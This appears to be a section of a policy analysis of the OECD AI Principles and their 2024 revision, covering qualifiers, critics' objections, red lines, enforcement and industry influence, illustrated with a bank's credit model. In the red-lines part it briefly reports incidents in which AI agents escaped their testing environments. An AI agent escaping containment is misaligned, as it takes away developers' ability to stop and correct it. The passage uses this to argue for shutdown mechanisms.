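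The OECD moved both duties because they apply to all the principles, not just to safety. That is a good reason, since even in 2019 the risks listed under the safety principle included privacy and bias. The move also changes the purpose of the records, because "to this end" used to refer to robust, secure and safe systems and now refers to accountability for every principle. The bank should therefore keep records that help show whether its model is fair, as well as whether it works.

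Giardini and Fritz matched 74 types of regulatory requirement, found in AI rules around the world, to the five principles. After they adjusted the matching to the 2024 text, the share of requirements under accountability rose by 8 percentage points to 32%, and by 16 points in Canada and the United States. The rise came from re-sorting existing requirements, so it doesn't show that governments had become keener on accountability.

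Ministers also changed "bias" to "harmful bias" in the list of risks. The OECD's report explains this as bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. The narrower term makes sense, because a credit model is supposed to be biased, in a broad statistical sense, towards people who repay. The drawback is that someone must decide which biases are harmful, and with a credit model the bank will usually decide first.

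According to the report, intellectual property was added to the list because concern about it had "increased dramatically" with generative AI. The report gives no separate reason for adding labour rights, which were already among the values in principle 1.2.

Finally, AI actors should now adopt "responsible business conduct", the OECD's term for standards that later became the basis of its due diligence guidance. Where appropriate, this includes co-operating with suppliers, users and other stakeholders. The report mentions hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions. For the bank, the obvious partners are the model's developer and the credit bureau, because the bank cannot repair the data alone.

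### The qualifiers

Most of these duties include a limiting phrase. The recurring limits are the context, the state of the art and the actor's role. A fourth limit, the actor's ability to act, applies only to risk management. The table shows where all four appear in the OECD's 2024 text.

| Duty | Main qualifiers | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Pursue beneficial outcomes | None | None |
| 1.2(a) Respect rights and values | None | None |
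| 1.2(b) Safeguards | Context, state of the art | None |
| 1.3 Information | Context, state of the art | "Where feasible and useful" (plain information only) |
| 1.4(a) Safe systems | None | "Unreasonable" risk |
| 1.4(b) Override and repair | None | "As appropriate", "undue" harm, "as needed" |
| 1.4(c) Information integrity | None | "Where technically feasible" |
| 1.5(a) Accountability | Roles, context, state of the art | None |
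| 1.5(b) Traceability | Context, state of the art | None |
| 1.5(c) Risk management | Roles, context, ability to act | "As appropriate" (co-operation only) |

The duty to respect human rights has no qualifier of its own, but principle 1.5 holds AI actors accountable for it only in line with their roles, the context and the state of the art. In 2024 ministers kept all four main qualifiers and added new limits, including both references to feasibility.

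There is a strong case for qualifiers because the same principles apply to a translation app and a self-driving car, and an error rate that is tolerable in one would be deadly in the other. The principles also apply to both a global developer and a small lender that bought its model. The lender can't retrain the model, but it can check its data and stop using the model, and the phrase "ability to act" draws attention to those steps. Without such phrases, governments would have had to write separate rules for each kind of system and firm, or set demands low enough for everyone to meet. Governments also wanted a text "flexible enough to stand the test of time".

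One of Clarke's two objections to the wording of principle 1.3 was that AI actors need only "commit to" transparency rather than provide it. This is true of the opening sentence, but in the next one the governments say that AI actors "should provide meaningful information".

The other objection, which Clarke also made to principle 1.2, was that "consistent with the state of art" absolves organisations when the technology is inadequate. Menaf instead takes the phrase to mean using the most advanced and recent methods available, in *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*. The two readings are compatible, because a bank can be expected to use the best available methods of explanation without being at fault if even those fail.

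Whether the bank must do more depends on which art the phrase refers to. Suppose nobody can explain the bank's model well, but a simpler model would predict repayment almost as accurately and give clear reasons. If the phrase refers to the art of explaining the model the bank has, the bank is excused, and Clarke is right. If it refers to the art of credit scoring, the bank has no excuse, because it could have chosen the simpler model. The governments did not rule out the first reading, but the second is better, because the first would let an organisation escape the duty by choosing an opaque system.

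Laws often use similarly vague words, such as "reasonable", but courts and regulators gradually settle what they mean. Nobody does this for the OECD's qualifiers. The bank decides what is appropriate to the context, and no one has the authority to overrule it unless a government has turned the principle into law.

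## What did critics say was missing, and how far do their objections hold?

Some critics thought governments had left whole subjects out of the principles, and even the strictest reading of the qualifiers would not satisfy them. Others wanted outright bans or some means of enforcement, and some thought the text suited industry too well.

### Clarke's 50 principles

Clarke made the most detailed complaint about coverage. Clarke checked the OECD text against 50 principles drawn from earlier documents and found phrases with much the same meaning for 20 of them (40%). The EU expert group's guidelines had matched 37 (74%), though Clarke thought that almost every other document had "very limited scope" too.

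The table shows some of the main omissions, with the nearest wording that the principles contain since the 2024 revision.

| Missing in 2019, according to Clarke | Nearest wording in the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| Human control of AI, including its autonomous behaviour | Capacity for human oversight; mechanisms to override a system |
| Avoiding deception | Making people aware that they are dealing with AI; addressing disinformation |
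| Avoiding manipulation of vulnerable people | Nothing specific, though autonomy is a listed value |
| Audits of safeguards | Record-keeping, but no audits |
| Making the responsible organisation easy to identify | None |
| Complaints procedures that work, and compliance with their results | Information that enables a challenge |

Ministers therefore narrowed the gap on human control but did little about redress. An applicant whom a bank turns down may never learn who built the model it used, and nobody has to reply if the applicant challenges the decision.

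The score is less useful than the list. One person did all the matching, and every principle counts equally, so keeping people physically safe earns the same single point as justifying the use of data. Longer documents also have more chances to match, which favours the EU guidelines.

Some of the matching is debatable as well. Clarke gave the OECD a point for compliance with human rights law but none for freedom of movement or freedom of expression, which that law protects. Adding those two would raise the score to 22. But Clarke also gave full points for weak wording, and counted a single clause on robust, secure and safe systems towards five of the 20 matches. Clarke thought five of the 20 fell short of reasonable expectations, and removing them would lower the score to 15. Neither figure is close to 37, although similar adjustments could change the EU's score too.

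The best defence of the OECD text is that a page acceptable to 42 governments has to rely on general duties. Those duties cover some of the omissions. A company that designs an app to exploit gambling addicts is plainly not respecting their autonomy, even though the principles don't mention addiction. But no general phrase implies a duty to identify the responsible organisation, and The Public Voice stated that duty in fourteen words. The OECD could have mentioned audits just as briefly.

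### Red lines

A red line prohibits a use or behaviour of AI regardless of safeguards. The five principles describe how AI actors should build and run their systems, but they contain no red lines and don't prohibit any kind of system.

While AIGO was still meeting, Rotenberg (2018), one of its civil society members, called for limits that "should not be crossed whatever the promised benefits" in a speech to senior officials in Paris, *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*. On the day governments adopted the principles, EPIC welcomed them but wanted governments to go further, repeating Rotenberg's earlier call for democracies to "establish red lines for certain AI applications".

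The Universal Guidelines, which Rotenberg was promoting, prohibit any institution from running a secret profiling system and any national government from giving its citizens or residents a general-purpose score. The Public Voice argued in its explanatory memorandum that such a score fixes a person's treatment in many areas of life at once. It accepted that companies might develop similar scores, but thought that competition and regulation could restrain them, whereas nothing could counterbalance a score assigned by the state. This rule would allow the bank's credit score, because a private lender uses it for one purpose.

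A government that scored its citizens could still publish the factors, keep good records, secure the system against attack and let people challenge their scores. It would then have a respectable argument under the third, fourth and fifth principles, and critics would have to show that the score violated the second. One argument for a ban is that it would make these safeguards irrelevant. Officials could still argue about whether a score that combines tax and welfare data is "general-purpose", but that dispute would be much narrower.

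The OECD Recommendation is non-binding, but that need not have kept it from including prohibitions. UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of AI is also non-binding, and BioEdge reports that it explicitly bans the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. A stronger argument against a ban is that the countries most likely to score their citizens would not have signed, so it would have applied mainly where it was least needed. But although Rotenberg's speech used China as the example, Rotenberg feared that any government could drift into scoring people because "the logic of the technology will almost require it". A ban would have been easy for democracies to accept in 2019, before their own agencies had systems to defend.

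The Public Voice's duty to terminate a system applies only once human control is no longer possible. By then the institution may also be unable to switch the system off, so the duty is useful only if someone built in a way to shut it down beforehand. The 2024 override clause calls for this.

This problem has become more practical with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) refers to recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. Such incidents show why a developer should be able to stop an agent. They would not necessarily trigger a duty to terminate, because the developer may still be able to stop an agent that has escaped.

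The campaign for red lines has since moved to the United Nations. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. According to the OECD's AI website, more than 200 prominent signatories and 50 organisations backed the call at its launch. More than 300 signatories and 90 organisations now back it.

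Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he repeated a call to launch negotiations on a binding instrument for lethal autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). If governments have yet to open negotiations on that one use, they are probably some way from a general agreement on red lines.

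### Enforcement

The principles are not binding, but their defenders can point to the influence of the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines. Rotenberg called the guidelines "the most enduring example of a forward-looking policy framework" in the field.

Clarke, also a privacy specialist, was more critical of the same history, arguing that the OECD led in 1980 but failed to build on its lead. On this account, European instruments drove later developments: a Council of Europe convention in 1981, an EU directive in 1995 and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. The two accounts are compatible if the OECD supplied ideas that legislators then made binding. But in that case the precedent is only moderately reassuring, because it means that the AI principles will matter only where legislators adopt them.

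In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI principles, the leaders of the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, none of which had signed the Recommendation. The endorsement is good evidence that very different governments find the wording acceptable, but much weaker evidence that the wording changes what they do, since neither set of principles is binding.

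The clearest sign of the Recommendation's influence on binding law is its revised definition of an AI system, which the OECD says both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted. Anyone can check this by comparing the texts, without relying on what governments report about themselves. But a definition only determines which systems a law covers and doesn't impose duties on their makers.

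The OECD also points to the 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions that its database held by January 2024, which it took to "demonstrate Adherents' commitment and continuing efforts in implementing the Principles". These figures are self-reported through a twice-yearly survey, in which officials can list a research fund or a training scheme even if its designers had never read the principles.

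Governments that never signed reported 170 of the 1,020 initiatives. Assuming that all 46 Adherents and the EU took part, they reported about 18 initiatives each, compared with about seven each for the other 23 jurisdictions. Signing might explain the difference, but so might money, because most Adherents are rich countries with large administrations. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, and 41 Adherents had one by 2024, but AI improved so much in those years that many governments would have written strategies without the Recommendation.

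Documents that refer to the principles are better evidence. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had drawn on the principles in their national strategies, and Denmark and Ireland put them into public-sector guidelines. This suggests that officials consulted the principles as they wrote. It is harder to tell whether they would have written something different without the principles, and a count of policies can't show this.

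Some adhering governments shared the critics' doubts. In a questionnaire for the OECD's review, most reported benefits from adhering, but some said the principles were hard to turn into practical measures, and several thought regulation was also necessary. One chart of the answers is based on only 17 replies and another on only seven.

### What the newer instruments check

Since 2024 the OECD has added ways to follow up on the Recommendation, but none amounts to enforcement. In February 2026 it published the OECD.AI Index, which tracks countries' progress. The OECD explains that the Index's five components correspond to the five recommendations to governments, not to the five values-based principles. A country could therefore do well on the Index even if no one has checked whether its banks explain their refusals. The Index also covers only OECD members, and the OECD does not intend it as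 a ranking or an absolute measure of implementation.

The Hiroshima reporting framework comes closer to the principles because it concerns what organisations do. In 2023, during Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the framework, which the OECD runs, organisations voluntarily publish reports on how they apply the code. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the framework builds on the AI principles.

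*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned. The reports were hard to compare because they ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and some covered particular models while others covered a whole company. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

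The OECD launched a simpler version in May 2026. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026), and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports between June and September. At least 20 pledges were therefore still outstanding, though organisations can submit at any time. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers. This should make the reports easier to compare, but it does not make them easier for outsiders to verify.

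The new version also includes questions about AI agents, which 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 20 of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to. That is low for the kind of assessment that matters most with agents, because the same model is far more dangerous with access to a payment system than without it. Organisations may do more than they report, but those that volunteer to report are probably more careful than average, so the figures may overstate how careful the industry is as a whole.

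The 2026 due diligence guidance is the most detailed of the new instruments, but it disappointed OECD Watch, which had spent two years pressing for stronger wording. OECD Watch called the guidance's failure to identify AI's many human and environmental risks "a serious gap". The complaint is a practical one, because a company that has to look for harms will find more of them if it knows what to look for.

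OECD Watch still recommended using the guidance, including in complaints, which suggests a partial remedy. Under the OECD's separate guidelines for multinational enterprises, governments run offices that hear complaints about companies' conduct. These offices mediate and cannot order compensation. But if the bank were a multinational, a group acting for people with merged credit files could cite the guidance to show what a responsible lender would have checked.

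### Industry influence

Clarke thought that the weakness of the principles "strengthens the hand" of companies, industry associations and government agencies that want to apply AI without due care. Clarke's explanation for the weakness was that the OECD has always put economic development first and treated social needs "more as a constraint than as an objective", and that the United States, which Clarke considered an outlier on responsible corporate behaviour, has always had a strong influence in its negotiations.

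There is good support for the claim that the text suits industry. The principles are voluntary, many of the duties have qualifiers, and the preamble promises to preserve incentives to innovate. Whether industry shaped the drafting is a separate question, and Clarke cited no lobbying and no clause that a company had written or removed.

The membership of AIGO is at most suggestive of where the text's qualifiers came from. Business had as many delegates as the unions and civil society together. Rotenberg recalled that the OECD had included business groups and trade unions in its structure from the outset but formally recognized civil society only in 2008. That gave business a long head start over civil society, but not over the unions. Governments, the largest bloc in AIGO, also had their own reasons to want a flexible text. Only the successive drafts could show whether a particular qualifier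 came from a company or a ministry.

The unions' conduct doesn't settle the question either. Although they did not get everything they had asked for in 2018, they kept working through the OECD and joined civil society groups in lobbying for a stronger due diligence text. They evidently thought the organisation was open to persuasion, but business could still have had more influence than they did.

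Businesses defend voluntary tools. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, the software company Salesforce presents the Hiroshima framework as a way to reduce the fragmentation of AI rules and to compete on openness. The OECD has also welcomed "industry-led openness" as a supplement to regulation. Businesses have a reasonable argument, since a company that operates in dozens of countries benefits from describing its practices once, and a voluntary scheme can start years before legislators agree on a binding one.

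However, the argument about competition depends on customers being able to tell good practice from bad, and Bogen and colleagues found that outsiders would struggle to do so. They noted that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. They also found that some leading developers, which face the most scrutiny and have the most resources, relied heavily on documents they had published themselves and stayed vague about how their policies worked in practice. Under those conditions, competition does little to reward careful companies or penalize careless ones.

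Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". Passengers don't compare airlines' safety reports before they fly, because a regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. No regulator has comparable power to enforce the OECD principles.
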